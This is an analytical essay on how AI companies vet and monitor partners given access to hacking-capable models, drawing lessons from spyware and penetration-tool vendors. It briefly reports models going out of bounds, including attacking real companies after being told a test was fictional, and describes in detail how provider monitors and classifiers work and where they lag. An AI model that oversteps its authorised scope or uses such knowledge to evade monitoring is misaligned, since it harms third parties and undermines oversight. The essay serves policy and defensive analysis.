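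WhatsApp's failed contempt motion against the spyware maker NSO shows how hard it can be to prove misuse from technical clues. An investigator at Meta linked 23 new accounts to NSO, but the company would not disclose exactly how, because spyware makers could then learn to avoid detection. Judge Hamilton called this "a calculated risk" and ruled that the evidence was not "clear and convincing" (Smalley (2026), *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). She did not find that NSO had obeyed the order (Rijo (2026), *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*). An AI company can act on weaker evidence, because it doesn't need a court's permission to close an account. But if the customer demanded to know why, the company would also have to choose between revealing its detection methods and withholding evidence.

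### Paragon

Paragon, another Israeli company, presented itself as the careful alternative, saying that it screened its customers strictly and sold its Graphite spyware to democratic governments. The American investment firm AE Industrial bought it in 2024.

In early 2025 WhatsApp warned some users that they had been targeted with Graphite. They included Francesco Cancellato, who edits the Italian news site Fanpage, and activists from Mediterranea Saving Humans, a charity that rescues migrants at sea. Italy was a Paragon customer, and Paragon cut it off soon after the warnings became public.

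An Italian parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services concluded that they had used Graphite on the rescuers with proper legal authorization, but it found no evidence that they had targeted Cancellato. Paragon said it had offered a way to check whether anyone had used its system against him, and that it ended its Italian contracts when the government declined. Italian officials objected that such a check would have exposed secret work to a foreign company. Citizen Lab later found traces of Graphite on the phone of a second Fanpage journalist, Ciro Pellegrino.

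Paragon treated its Italian customer more firmly than Hacking Team had treated Ethiopia, and gave up revenue to do so. Perhaps that was easier because Paragon's reputation depended on being selective. But selling to a democracy did not prevent the spyware from being used against activists, because Italian law allowed the intelligence services to watch them. Paragon also needed its customer's cooperation to find out who had targeted a journalist.

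### The same weaknesses in AI programs

Daybreak's rule on targets is better than Hacking Team's because it requires permission from the target's owner. A company can't authorize itself to attack a stranger's network the way Ethiopia could declare a critic a terrorist. The rule would be hard to apply to governments, though, and Google's Fairwind program is partly for them. An intelligence agency that breaks into a foreign network does not have the owner's consent, so a provider that allowed such work would have to rely on the agency's own law, as Hacking Team did.

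Customers of AI companies also judge much of their own compliance. OpenAI asks them for legal attestations, and a false one would presumably give the company grounds to close the account. But on each job, a security firm still decides for itself whether its client's agreement covers an additional machine.

Money should distort these decisions less at an AI company, at least with small customers. Hacking Team was a few months from running out of cash, while losing a sixty-person security firm would barely affect OpenAI's finances. The financial pressure is greater with large partners. Microsoft belongs to Project Glasswing and also offers the model through its cloud service, so Anthropic would lose much more than one customer's fees by expelling it.

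The biggest difference is that a company hosting its own model may be able to see what customers ask for, depending on what it keeps and reviews. This may not help much, since Hacking Team's staff knew about some targets and did nothing useful with the knowledge.

An AI provider may also get less help from outsiders. Citizen Lab and WhatsApp, rather than the sellers, uncovered the suspicious targets in all three spyware cases, partly because spyware leaves traces that can identify its maker. A hospital that finds an intruder on its network would have much more trouble working out that GPT-6 Cyber wrote the exploit, so it wouldn't know to complain to OpenAI.

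### Checking that a target has agreed

A provider that read every request would still have to find out whether the target's owner had agreed to the attack, because authorized and criminal attacks can look the same. OpenAI does not appear to have described a routine way to confirm the owner's permission.

Suppose the sixty-person firm that tests hospitals had to prove its permission before each job. The provider could ask for the signed agreement, with the dates and the systems it covers, and then call the hospital on a number it had looked up itself. GAO similarly recommended that sellers of radioactive materials confirm licences with the regulator. A call would catch most forgeries, but it would take staff time on every job. The provider would also learn which hospitals were having their defenses tested, which some hospitals would want kept private.

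Software could do some of this faster. Organizations that issue security certificates for websites already make applicants prove that they control an address, for example by putting a supplied code on the site. An AI provider could make customers prove that they control a target in the same way. A hospital's technical staff could do this in minutes for a public website, but the method is less useful for machines on the hospital's internal network, which the provider can't reach. A hospital that rents its servers could also pass the check even if the company that owns them hasn't agreed to an attack on them.

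Permission to test some targets is already public. Many technology companies run bug bounty programs, which reward outsiders for finding flaws and usually list the systems they may test. A provider could check requests against those lists if it kept up with changes and with the methods each company forbids.

Much security research has no outside target. A researcher can attack a copy of a program on her own computer without anyone's permission and produce an exploit that works on everyone else's copy. OpenAI's researchers did not need server owners' permission to write exploits for the Linux kernel, and a Daybreak Red customer wouldn't either. Permission is needed only when someone uses the exploit on another person's machine, and the model may not be involved in that step.

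The model's own judgment is a weak substitute for checking how customers use it. At Irregular, models attacked real companies after testers had told them that the exercise was fictional, and a dishonest customer could deliberately make the same false claim. Training a model to doubt such claims would make it refuse honest testers more often, because their practice networks are supposed to look real.

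Controlling the model's connections would probably be more reliable. The provider could route the model's traffic through a gateway that reached only systems whose owners had confirmed the test. That would make scope creep harder, since a tester would need another confirmation to add a server. But a customer who wanted to hide a target could have the model write the exploit against a private copy of the target, then run the exploit himself from another computer.

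## Growing partner lists and onward access

Every new partner brings its own staff, computers and clients, and in 2026 the AI companies added partners quickly. Project Glasswing started in April with about 50 partners. In June Anthropic added about 150 more, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program, so organizations it had never invited could apply to use a Mythos model.

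By April, OpenAI was expanding its February pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) counted thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved "organizations and workspaces". One company can have several workspaces, so there may be far fewer than 2,000 companies. OpenAI did not say how many had Red access.

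| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| February | | Pilot opens |
| April | About 50 partners | Expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams |
| June | About 200 partners | Security companies may start using the models in products they sell |
| August | Enterprise customers can scan their code with Mythos 5 | 16 named companies in the partner program |
| September | | 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces; over 35 partner products and services |
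| October | Open applications for Mythos models | |

OpenAI also subsidizes the growth. In April it offered $10 million in credits (OpenAI, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026). In September it committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support, and wants defenders to use the money within six months.

### The case for more partners

The providers argue that more defenders will fix more flaws, and that defenders have little time. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Attackers could then find any flaws that defenders hadn't fixed. Fifty large companies can't repair most of the world's software, and a water utility's engineers know its systems better than Apple's do. Anthropic therefore expects that hundreds of thousands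 of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools.

Glasswing's results support the first half of the argument. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic surveyed only some partners and thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. Reviewers, nearly all from independent firms, also checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had reported in open-source software and rated high or critical. Anthropic reported that 90.6% were real.

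Fixing the flaws has been much slower. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, describes an outside analysis of Anthropic's public record of disclosed flaws. Of 26,153 findings, 2,736 had reached that record and only 202 were marked "fixed". These findings are separate from the partner survey, in which fewer than half of the partners revealed how many flaws they had patched. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the risk had not yet fallen enough. The shortage of fixes weakens the case for adding partners who mostly find flaws in other people's code and strengthens the case for adding maintainers who can repair it.

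### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose each partner has the same chance *p* of leaking in a given year, and one partner's leak makes no difference to another's. A single partner gets through the year without a leak with probability 1 − *p*, and all *N* partners do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

| Partners | Chance of a leak if *p* is 1% | Expected leaks a year if *p* is 1% | Chance of a leak if *p* is 0.1% |
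|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 0.5 | 5% |
| 150 | 78% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 200 | 87% | 2 | 18% |
| 2,000 | Almost 100% | 20 | 86% |

Nobody has measured *p* for an AI program, and both values in the table are illustrations. MAPP, Microsoft's early-warning program, offers a very rough comparison, with three known or suspected leaks in 17 years. If it averaged 80 partners, the rate was about 0.2% per partner per year. At that rate, a program with 200 partners would have about a one in three chance of a leak each year. But the count misses leaks nobody noticed, and two of the three may not have happened.

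Partners also differ in how likely they are to leak. If five of 50 partners each have a 5.5% chance of leaking and the other 45 each have a 0.5% chance, the average is still 1% and the chance of at least one leak barely changes. But those five partners account for more than half of the expected leaks, so a provider would gain more from checking them closely than from checking everyone a little harder.

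The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that partners leak independently, because partners share contractors. In an extreme case, all 50 partners use the same contractor and can leak only through a breach there, which has a 1% chance of happening. Each partner's chance of leaking is still 1%, and the chance of at least one leak falls from 39% to 1%, but a breach would make all 50 leak together. In practice, the contractor's risk would add to the partners' own, making both at least one leak and a mass leak more likely.

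The two companies' programs also share partners. Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks appear both on Glasswing's launch list and among the first organizations OpenAI named in April. An intruder with the right accounts at one of them might reach both companies' models.

A count of partners omits some routes to access. The outsiders who got into Mythos Preview in April reportedly did so through one of Anthropic's own contractors, not through a partner. The count also doesn't show how many people each partner lets in. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets a limit of 25 users for each organization in the Specialized tier, to which Glasswing's members are moving. If all 200 or so members reached that limit, about 5,000 people would have access.

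Leaks also differ in how much they expose. Todd describes a test of multi-stage hacking operations in which the safeguards at Anthropic's lowest tier, Defense, blocked 46 of 50 attempts. At the next tier, Red Team, the safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34. A stolen Defense account is therefore much less useful to an attacker than a stolen Red Team account, so Anthropic can add many more partners at the Defense tier for the same risk.

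Adding a partner to a long list still increases the expected harm, even when at least one leak is already almost certain. The provider of a hosted model can close each stolen account, so a second leak does new harm, whereas a second leak of a secret that is worthless once it gets out would do little. At a *p* of 1%, the 201st partner adds 0.01 expected leaks a year, just as the first one did, and is worth admitting only if the benefit justifies that risk.

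### Who checks the final user

Partners can also extend access to people who are not on the list. OpenAI's participant terms allow a customer to give access only to its own personnel who have a valid need for it. The customer may not share its credentials with outsiders, and it needs OpenAI's written consent before sharing or selling access to the model's capabilities. The terms for government work go further and rule out resale, proxying (relaying outsiders' requests through an approved account) and embedding the model in a product. Contractors may use the government version, but only for the approved government work.

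OpenAI's partner program, which ITPro reported on in June, is the exception to these terms. One member is the security company Sophos. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, Sophos uses the models in a service called Managed Risk to confirm that an attacker could really exploit a weakness, and to guide repairs that its analysts review. A small clinic that bought the service and outsourced its computer support would create a chain like this:

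| Link | What it receives | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Sophos | Direct access to the models | OpenAI |
| Sophos's analysts | The models' answers | Sophos, as their employer; OpenAI may also approve their accounts |
| The clinic | Findings about its own network | Sophos, as the seller |
| The clinic's support contractor | The same findings | The clinic, if anyone |

OpenAI has a direct relationship only with its partners, not with their customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that access to the models stays with the partner and that partners agree the limits of each job with their customers. It says safeguards "can include" identity checks, defined testing scopes, logging and monitoring, depending on the work. Sophos may well do all of this, but that wording doesn't guarantee that every partner will.

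The people at the bottom of the chain also get much less than those at the top. A dishonest support contractor would learn how to break into one clinic, which is bad for the clinic but much less dangerous than having a model that can write exploits for almost anything. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues, about the company's own products, that the greatest danger comes from users who can steer the model directly, and that someone who receives only a patch or a security alert poses much less risk.

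The argument holds as long as the product limits what the customer can ask for and receive. But the model still reads the customer's code and files, and text hidden in them can influence what it does. A finding can also affect others who use the same code. For example, Anthropic lets companies on its Enterprise plan scan their own code with Mythos 5. If that code includes an open-source library that thousands of others use, a company could learn of a flaw in everyone else's copy without direct access to the model.

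Anthropic's rules for partners' products are more specific than OpenAI's public description. Members of Anthropic's program may use the models only for their own organization's security unless Anthropic separately approves each service or product. In a managed service, the partner's staff must operate the model, and the customer may receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Products in which customers can't direct the model or see its raw output are eligible at the Defense tier. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

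These rules greatly reduce what a curious customer can do, but they don't remove the risk at the partner. A partner whose product has thousands of customers sends the provider many varied requests, so a thief who took over its connection would be harder to notice than one using a small firm's account.

### Pressure to keep adding

Security companies compete partly on which models they can use. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that security vendors were scrambling to get such models into their products. Admitting one vendor gives its rivals a good reason to demand access too. The AI companies also earn money from restricted models, and Axios noted that both were considering going public. OpenAI's subsidy adds time pressure, because defenders would have to use about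 $167 million a month to use up $1 billion in six months, and slow approvals would make that harder.

Smaller organizations have a strong case for access on grounds of fairness, because they face the same attackers with fewer staff. In May Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that contracts should not stop anyone from warning others about urgent risks. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic loosened its rules so that partners could share important findings outside the program. Sharing findings helps organizations outside the program without giving them the model, as do Anthropic's free scans for open-source projects, which began in October. Neither measure is enough for a team that has to test its own unusual equipment, but many small organizations mainly need the patch.

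Governments are harder to refuse because the same government may be both a customer and a regulator, and the US government may also advise on which other partners to admit. OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government in September to protect civilian infrastructure. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a month with OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. The US National Security Agency, which conducts electronic spying and also defends government networks, wants access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). OpenAI's government terms forbid offensive operations, but an approved government can still misuse a tool.

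### Telling expansion from drift

A longer list is easier to defend if the provider published the criteria before it chose the partners. Anthropic now does this in some detail. A penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team access needs one recognized credential, such as a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for reporting a flaw. A smaller firm without one can show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. This second route lets in honest small firms without relying only on their own claims. Anthropic is also raising its security standards as the program grows. From December 15, the Defense tier will require phishing-resistant login methods and will no longer allow API keys.

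New uses should also need new approval. Anthropic reviews each outside product separately, and OpenAI requires a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. But Anthropic's tiers include "new models moving forward", and have gained Mythos 5.2 since October. A partner can therefore get access to more powerful models every few months without anyone reviewing whether it should have them, although Anthropic can adjust the safeguards for a whole tier.

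If approvals expired, programs would have to answer that question. Anthropic's published rules limit some API keys to seven days but give no date on which the approval itself ends. OpenAI requires customers to report any material change in what they said on their application, but this works only if the customer notices the change and admits it. With an expiry date, a partner that did nothing would lose its access. But yearly renewal for 2,000 organizations would mean about eight reviews every working day, and Anthropic's Red Team reviews are already running past their two-week target because of high demand.

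Glasswing's own members would be a good place to start re-vetting partners. A new applicant for the Specialized tier must show that it has authority to test systems such as power grids, and must explain which tasks the Red Team tier would not let it do. Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members into the Specialized tier, but it is unclear whether they must meet the same standard. They may not gain much from the move, because Glasswing already gave them Mythos with few restrictions. But Anthropic admitted many of them so they could find flaws in their own software, and a company that applied today for the same purpose would probably get a lower tier.

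## Copies that cannot be recalled

If Anthropic re-vetted a Glasswing member and decided to remove it, closing the member's account would end its access to the model, because the member never had a copy. A company that sells software for customers to install has much less control. It can build a licence check into the program, but the check runs on the customer's computer, where a skilled person can remove it and keep using the program after the seller cancels the licence.

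Cobalt Strike is the best-documented case. Its seller vets every buyer, and criminals have used it for more than a decade anyway.

### How Fortra chooses its buyers

Once inside a network, security testers use Cobalt Strike to imitate what a real intruder would do next. They install a small program called Beacon on a machine, and Beacon takes instructions from a control server that they run. Intruders want the same control over a machine, and Fortra, the vendor, acknowledges that the product "aspires to differ little from the advanced threat malware it emulates."

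Fortra screens every order and trial request for signs of deception, and checks those from abroad against the US government's lists of prohibited buyers. It also considers the buyer's location and whether they have a plausible use for Cobalt Strike. Some customers must sign a statement about how they will use it. Licences start at $3,540 per user a year, according to Fortra's *Request Cobalt Strike Pricing*. Fortra deliberately makes the trial version worse at evading defenses. The full version puts a customer identifier into the files it generates, which could help an investigator trace an attack to a licence.

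Asking why an applicant needs a tool can catch an impostor whom an identity check would miss. Strategic Cyber LLC, which sold Cobalt Strike before Fortra acquired the company, received a trial request from someone claiming to be a detective in a small-town police department. The department and its email address were real, but the company couldn't see why a small police force would need the tool, and refused. A strangely worded follow-up came from the same address, which turned out to belong to the department's photocopier. The company concluded that someone had hacked the department, and called to warn it.

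### How criminals got it anyway

Most criminals never face these checks, because they use "cracked" copies, older versions that someone has altered to run without a valid licence. The UK's National Crime Agency dates the trade in pirated copies to the mid-2010s. The legal product comes with training guides and videos, so criminals with little money or skill could learn to use the pirated one. Thomas reports in *Cracked Brute Ratel C4 framework proliferates across the cybercriminal underground* that someone posted the source code of version 4.0 on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in November 2020. Hacking Team lost control of its spyware code in much the same way in 2015.

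Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links the types of ransomware associated with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organizations in over 19 countries. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attackers who shut down most of the Irish health service's computers in 2021 used a cracked copy. Microsoft also saw people acting for the Russian, Chinese, Vietnamese and Iranian governments use cracked copies.

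Other criminals bought real licences through intermediaries. In 2022 a Ukrainian researcher leaked almost two years of internal chats from Conti, then the most successful ransomware gang. Krebs on Security (2022) found in the chats that Conti had spent $60,000 to get a valid Cobalt Strike licence. About half of that seems to have paid for the licence itself, and the rest went to a legitimate company that secretly bought it for the gang.

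The buyer was a real business, so checks on its identity and record could easily have found no problems. Investigators might later have traced the buyer through the customer identifier, if they had found a file from one of Conti's attacks and the gang hadn't removed the identifier from it. Nobody in the chats explains why Conti paid for something it could get free. It probably wanted a current version, since security products were becoming good at detecting the old ones.

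### Taking down the servers

Fortra can't delete a program from a criminal's computer, so the clean-up has targeted the control servers, which have to be reachable over the internet. On March 31, 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that health organizations use to share information about threats, to disrupt servers running cracked copies. The three organizations notified internet providers and national response teams, which could take the servers offline and cut the criminals off from infected machines. The companies also made copyright claims over the altered code. Microsoft expected the criminals to try again.

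In the last week of June 2024, police in several countries carried out a larger operation, Morpheus. The National Crime Agency, which led it, reported action against 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of the instances (86%) were offline.

Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* (March 2025) reports that the number of unauthorized copies "observed in the wild" fell by 80% in two years. Fortra and its partners seized more than 200 internet domains. The average time between spotting a copy and taking it down was under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide.

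Fortra didn't publish the counts behind the 80% figure. It presumably counted copies detected online, since nobody can count the ones stored on criminals' disks. The figure therefore measures how much criminals were visibly using Cobalt Strike, and almost every copy they had in 2023 could still exist.

### Enforcement or a change of tools

Spamhaus, which tracks internet abuse, publishes counts that allow a rough test of Fortra's figure. Every six months it reports how many control servers it has found for each type of malicious software. Sliver, an alternative to Cobalt Strike, is open source, so anyone can download it without vetting.

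| Half-year | Cobalt Strike servers | Sliver servers |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | 5,628 | |
| January–June 2024 | 3,348 | |
| July–December 2024 | About 3,750 | |
| January–June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 |

The 80% drop Fortra reported doesn't fit these numbers. An 80% drop to about 3,750 servers would have to start from almost 19,000, but Spamhaus found only about 16,700 control servers of all kinds in the first half of 2023. The two organizations must be counting different things. Cobalt Strike became less common by Spamhaus's count too, but the drop was much smaller than Fortra reported.

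The timing is also a reason not to give Morpheus much credit. The 41% drop recorded in Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2024) covers the six months that ended as the operation took place, so the takedowns can hardly have caused it. Spamhaus found 12% more servers in the following half-year. Criminals could rent new servers and reinstall their copies. The rise doesn't prove that the operation failed, though, because a gang that has to replace its server every two weeks appears in the count more often than one that can keep the same server for months.

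The 2023 court order may have contributed to the early drop, but it's hard to say how much without a comparison group of similar tools that the companies left alone.

In 2026, the number of Cobalt Strike servers fell by 68% in six months while the number of Sliver servers rose by 58%, putting Sliver in first place, according to Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026). Spamhaus couldn't tell whether enforcement, a move to other tools or both had caused the change.

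Its other figures suggest that much of the drop in Cobalt Strike servers came from users switching to other tools. Cobalt Strike, Sliver and a third testing tool, Havoc, had 5,870 servers between them in late 2025. In early 2026, those three and DeimosC2, a newcomer to the list, had 4,577. That is a fall of 22%, compared with 30% for malicious control servers of all kinds. Cobalt Strike's share of the testing-tool servers fell from 59% to 24%. If enforcement had simply put its users out of business, the whole group should have shrunk much more.

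But Sliver gained only 1,104 servers while Cobalt Strike lost 2,341, so a switch to Sliver can explain at most about half of the loss. Some of the rest may be noise. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* describes a sharp, brief increase in December 2025 from one little-known organization's networks. If Spamhaus counted those servers too, the fall that followed looks steeper than it was.

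Other trackers saw the same shift happen more slowly. Penny, Igoe and colleagues (2025) reported in *2025 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* that Sliver and Brute Ratel servers increased during 2024 as Cobalt Strike servers declined. In its *2025 Year in Review* (2026), Recorded Future reported that Cobalt Strike accounted for just over half of the control servers for such tools in 2025, down from about two-thirds the year before. The company attributes the smaller share partly to a slight decline in Cobalt Strike and partly to tracking more tools. It also cites the leaked source code as one reason Cobalt Strike has lasted so long.

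Enforcement and a change of tools can both be part of the explanation, because frequent takedowns give criminals a good reason to switch. Detection is another reason, since security companies have had years to study Cobalt Strike. Whatever the cause, Fortra benefits when criminals stop using its product, but the switch doesn't help a hospital that is attacked with Sliver instead.

### Brute Ratel

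Brute Ratel, a newer penetration testing tool, went from being sold under licences that its seller could revoke to being available in a copy that he couldn't. Chetan Nayak, a former professional tester, developed the tool and sold it to companies he had vetted. He had 480 users at 350 customers in 2022, according to iTnews' *Threat actors abuse penetration testing tool for attacks*.

The Center for Internet Security's *Brute Ratel* describes how Nayak's team looked into a buyer's business and work history, confirmed that the buyer had an official email address and domain, and accepted payment only by bank transfer. The team reserved the right to cancel the licence of anyone who misused the tool.

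In May 2022 someone uploaded a file containing Brute Ratel to VirusTotal, a website that runs suspicious files past many security products. Unit 42's *When Pentest Tools Go Brutal* reported that all 56 products rated it harmless. Nayak said the attackers had obtained a licence leaked by a customer's aggrieved employee. Vitali Kremez, who ran the security company AdvIntel, told reporters that former members of Conti were also setting up fake American companies to pass the verification, according to SC Media's *Novel threat simulation tool increasingly exploited by hackers*.

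Up to this point Nayak could respond by revoking the licences, and he said he had. Then on September 13, 2022, someone uploaded a full copy of version 1.2.2 to VirusTotal. A Russian-speaking group called Molecules removed the licence check, and the cracked version was soon on the main criminal forums. Nayak could not revoke access for anyone who had the cracked copy.

Thomas, writing soon afterwards, expected criminals to adopt Brute Ratel much as they had adopted Cobalt Strike, but for at least six months they didn't. In *The Phantom Menace*, Gallagher (2023) searched customer data from the security company Sophos between September 2022 and March 2023 and found fewer than 20 detections of Brute Ratel outside tests, compared with thousands for Cobalt Strike. Sophos may not have recognized every use of Brute Ratel, because it blocked some attacks as generic malware without identifying the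 tool.

Gallagher gives several possible reasons. Criminals complained about the interface and already had Cobalt Strike for free. Nayak had made later versions harder to crack, so perhaps only people who could hide behind a front company were getting them. The leak had also put the program on a website that security companies watch, so they could study it and improve their defenses. The last reason is encouraging, but it depended on where the copy surfaced, since defenders could not have studied a copy that passed privately between two gangs.

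The relief was also temporary. By the second half of 2024, Brute Ratel had entered Spamhaus's list of the 20 most common types of malicious software at number 19.

Criminal sellers were asking $4,000 for a recent version in 2023, only $1,000 more than Nayak charged. If those offers were genuine, his vetting raised the price for criminals by about a third. Conti had paid roughly double the normal price for Cobalt Strike, but it took in at least $180 million in 2021, so either sum would have been small for it. Vetting of this kind probably keeps out amateurs far better than it keeps out organized criminals.

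A seller can make the checks stricter. MDSec, which sells a rival tool called Nighthawk, asks who ultimately owns the buyer and where the users are, and asks for documents about the intended use. It sells at least three licences at a time and refuses individuals and one-person firms, a policy that drew public criticism. Asking about ownership would help against a newly invented company but would do little against a genuine one that had agreed to buy for a gang, as Conti's supplier did. Vetting buyers also doesn't help once a working copy is circulating.

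### What can leave a hosted model

Three things of value could leave an AI program: the model's weights, its answers, and a collection of answers large enough to train an imitation. Hosting the model stops partners from copying the weights and slows imitation, but it has no effect on an answer once a partner has received it.

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a file of them is essentially the model. Anyone who has the file and enough computers can run the model without the provider, retrain it to stop refusing, and make more copies. The provider's account checks and filters are separate from the file, so a thief wouldn't have to get around them. A Daybreak or Glasswing partner never receives the weights, so a dishonest one can't pass them on the way Conti's supplier passed on its licence. A provider that installed a model on a customer's own computers would lose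 this very valuable protection.

Hosting doesn't protect the weights from theft at the provider or at the cloud companies that run the model for it. The clean-up of Cobalt Strike suggests that stolen weights would be harder to deal with than stolen software. Police could find cracked copies because the control servers had to be on the internet. A government that stole a model could run it on a closed network, leaving no public servers for Spamhaus to count. Cobalt Strike also became less useful as security products learned to recognize it, whereas a model can write different code for every attack. A stolen model would fall behind newer ones but keep the skills it had when it was stolen.

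If a Red customer had collected 948 Linux exploits, as many as OpenAI's researchers did, it would still have all of them after OpenAI closed its account.

Providers have a remedy that Fortra never had, because a patch disables every copy of an exploit at once. A provider that removed a partner for misuse could review the partner's past sessions, if it had kept them, and report any flaws it found there to the software's makers. It would need to do this quickly, and the makers would need to fix the flaws much faster than they have fixed the ones Anthropic disclosed.

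Patching doesn't protect against outputs that don't depend on a particular flaw. A partner could ask a model to write a private equivalent of Cobalt Strike and keep the tool indefinitely. The tool would have no licence check or customer identifier, and security companies wouldn't have seen it before.

### Training an imitation

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

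Chinese officials had already responded to such complaints before the advisory, defending distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models, so the American complaint is mainly about permission and scale. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

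The provider of a hosted model can limit how much each account uses, look for requests that resemble the collection of training data, and close accounts. These measures slow an imitator down, and a few months' delay is valuable when models improve as fast as they did in 2026. But an imitator can spread its requests over many accounts, and it keeps the answers it collected before the provider noticed.

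Partner vetting does little to stop an imitator from copying a model's general abilities, because ordinary public accounts are enough for that. It matters more for hacking abilities. In August, an imitator who sent advanced hacking requests to the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol would have received mostly refusals, while a dishonest Red customer could have saved GPT-5.6-Cyber's answers as training examples. A partner that legitimately scans millions of lines of code every week could also hide the collection in its ordinary traffic.

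Anthropic's rule that managed-service customers may receive only finished, reviewed work makes it harder for them to train an imitation of the model, because a list of repairs is much less useful for training than the full record of how the model found and exploited each flaw. The partner's own staff can still see that record, and if they save it, the partner can continue training its own imitation after Anthropic closes the account.

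## Monitoring that falls behind the volume of use

Closing an account stops a partner's misuse only if the provider notices it in time. The evidence is mixed in with more harmless requests than anyone can read.

### From a request to a closed account

OpenAI requires continuous monitoring for both Daybreak tiers, according to *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*, an article on the news site it-daily. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the model, explains how OpenAI does much of its monitoring.

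If a tester at our sixty-person firm asks Astra for help with an attack on a hospital's network, the record includes the request and the answer. When the model is working as an agent, running commands and using other software by itself, the record can also include its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. How long the record is kept depends on the customer's contract.

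Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, scan the conversation as it happens. A fast one checks only whether the subject is cybersecurity or another area that worries OpenAI. If it is, a slower model identifies what kind of threat the answer might pose and can block the answer. For riskier uses, OpenAI also monitors the internal computations of the model writing the answer. When these suggest that something harmful is coming, the system holds back the answer until another check finishes.

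The provider has to connect what happens in separate sessions and accounts, because steps that look harmless alone can add up to an attack. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* includes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from a student. To connect them, the provider has to know that the same person asked both, which is difficult when a business sends many customers' requests through one account. OpenAI lets such businesses attach a label for each end user.

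An account that crosses a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a human review. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, make the model refuse more requests, restrict the model's hacking abilities, or suspend or ban the user. The company calls such enforcement "a coarse tool" because it also affects some defenders.

A provider can block an answer before the user sees it, but stopping an agent already at work is harder. With Astra, OpenAI introduced a monitor that checks for agents exceeding their instructions, for example by moving sensitive data without authorization. It runs alongside the agent and can automatically pause or end the conversation, but OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes. It can only send an alert on some kinds of connection.

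Noticing a problem usually takes much longer than stopping it. When models went out of bounds in the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, it took three days to detect the behavior and about an hour to contain it.

### Why approved users are harder to monitor

A request for a working exploit is a warning sign when it comes from an ordinary user, but it may be routine work for an approved security researcher.

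In OpenAI's tests, Blue access raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate from 5% under standard safeguards to 90% on tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, and from 8% to 66% on simulated attacks on a customer's systems. Blue access hardly changed how Sol handled the most advanced hacking requests, but it allowed much more work that resembles the early stages of an attack. A monitor that treated all of this work as suspicious would flag people for doing what OpenAI had approved them to do.

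The problem is worse at the higher tiers. The safeguards at Anthropic's Red Team tier blocked nothing in the test of multi-stage hacking, so Anthropic has to rely on spotting misuse afterwards.

It would be most useful to know whether the target's owner had agreed to the test, but a provider can rarely confirm this. The provider can look for changes in behavior, such as a login from a new country or a sudden interest in power stations at a firm that tests hospitals. This should work better against a thief using a stolen account than against an insider whose habits stay the same. Even theft can be hard to detect in a busy account, as METR found when someone used its stolen key for three weeks.

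OpenAI's assessment of how people might misuse Astra includes compromised accounts and trusted users working outside their approved scope. OpenAI also states that its trusted access programs don't remove monitoring or permit the most dangerous kinds of help.

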